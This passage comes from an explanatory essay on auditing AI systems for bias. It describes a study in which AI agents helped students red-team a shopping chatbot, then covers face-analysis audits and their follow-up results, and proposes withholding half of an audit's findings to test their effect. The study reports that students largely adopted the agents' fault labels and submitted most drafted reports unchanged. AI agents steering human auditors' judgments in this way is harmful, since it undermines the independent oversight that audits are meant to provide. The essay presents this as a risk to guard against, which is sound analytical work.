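Software could help companies handle more reports. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built a system in which AI agents suggest tests, flag possible faults, draft reports and group the findings for practitioners. The team, which included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and eBay, tested the system on a shopping chatbot they had made themselves. Bias was only one of eight kinds of fault they looked for.

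In one study, 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming, spent 12 minutes looking for faults with help from agents and 12 minutes without it. With the agents' help, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of tests. But the students decided what counted as a success, and the agents may have changed that judgment by repeatedly pointing out faults.

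There are signs that the agents' help influenced the students' judgments. One agent flagged a fault in 275 of the 310 exchanges in which students had help, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of fault. Yet the students counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attempts to make the chatbot fail, so some may have kept the agent's label without believing that the chatbot had failed. They also rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged.

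A serious problem for community-led audits is that a company might invite patients because they notice things its staff miss, then receive reports that consist mostly of a language model's opinions. Some students also began to write tests in the style of the agent's suggestions. Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the agent's would reduce this risk, as would keeping both in the record.

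Four practitioners from online retail then reviewed the students' findings. One started with the most common type of fault, another with the most severe, and a third with privacy, fairness and breaches of policy, however rare. One practitioner immediately asked whether the model was at fault or a moderation layer was missing. They also wanted to repeat a successful test under the same conditions after a fix, and to compare results between versions.

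Park and colleagues recommend saving the whole conversation, the reason for calling it a failure, and the versions of both the chatbot and the auditing agents. Without a record of the agents' versions, a company might report that bias had fallen when it had only switched to less sensitive auditing agents. The study ended before anyone fixed the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether better records lead to better systems.

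### Does publicity work?

Face analysis provides the clearest evidence that publicizing audit findings can reduce bias. In 2018, researchers published an audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the three products again after the companies released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group.

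The comparison with unnamed companies makes it more likely that publicity was responsible for the improvement, but there were only five companies, and the named ones were not chosen at random. The researchers also used the same photographs both times. The named companies knew what the test contained, so their software may have improved more on those photographs than on others.

Publicity can also prompt other companies to check their products. After the care-management study, the vendor Milliman (2020) used the study's definition of bias to test two of its models for Medicare patients. It reported no sign of bias, though it was assessing its own products.

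The follow-up evidence varies a great deal from one audited system to another:

| System | What changed | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Face analysis from three named companies | New versions | Errors fell sharply on a repeat of the same test |
| Care-management algorithm | A new target, built with the developer | The gap fell by 84% in the developer's data, but its use in the product is unconfirmed |
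| Twitter's image cropping | More pictures shown whole | Those pictures avoid the fault, but the change came before the bias bounty |
| Upstart's credit model | A stricter threshold for gaps, but not the monitor's standard for accepting an alternative | The monitor did not verify the company's new search method |
| VioGén, the Spanish risk tool | An updated version | A partner in the audit says it contributed, but gives no measurement |

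None of these systems is a language model. It is harder to connect an improvement to an audit with language models, because developers replace them often and change many things at once. In 2026, for example, Young and Matthews found no racial gap in pain ratings, but that could be due to earlier audits, to better training in general or to the format of their test.

Auditors could distinguish between these explanations by sending the developer a random half of their findings and withholding the rest. If the next version improved much more on the half the developer had seen, the audit probably caused the extra improvement. If it improved equally on both halves, the developer had either fixed the underlying cause or would have improved the model anyway. Auditors would need to disclose the most dangerous faults at once and leave them out of the comparison, because delaying a fix to a harmful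 medical answer would be hard to justify.
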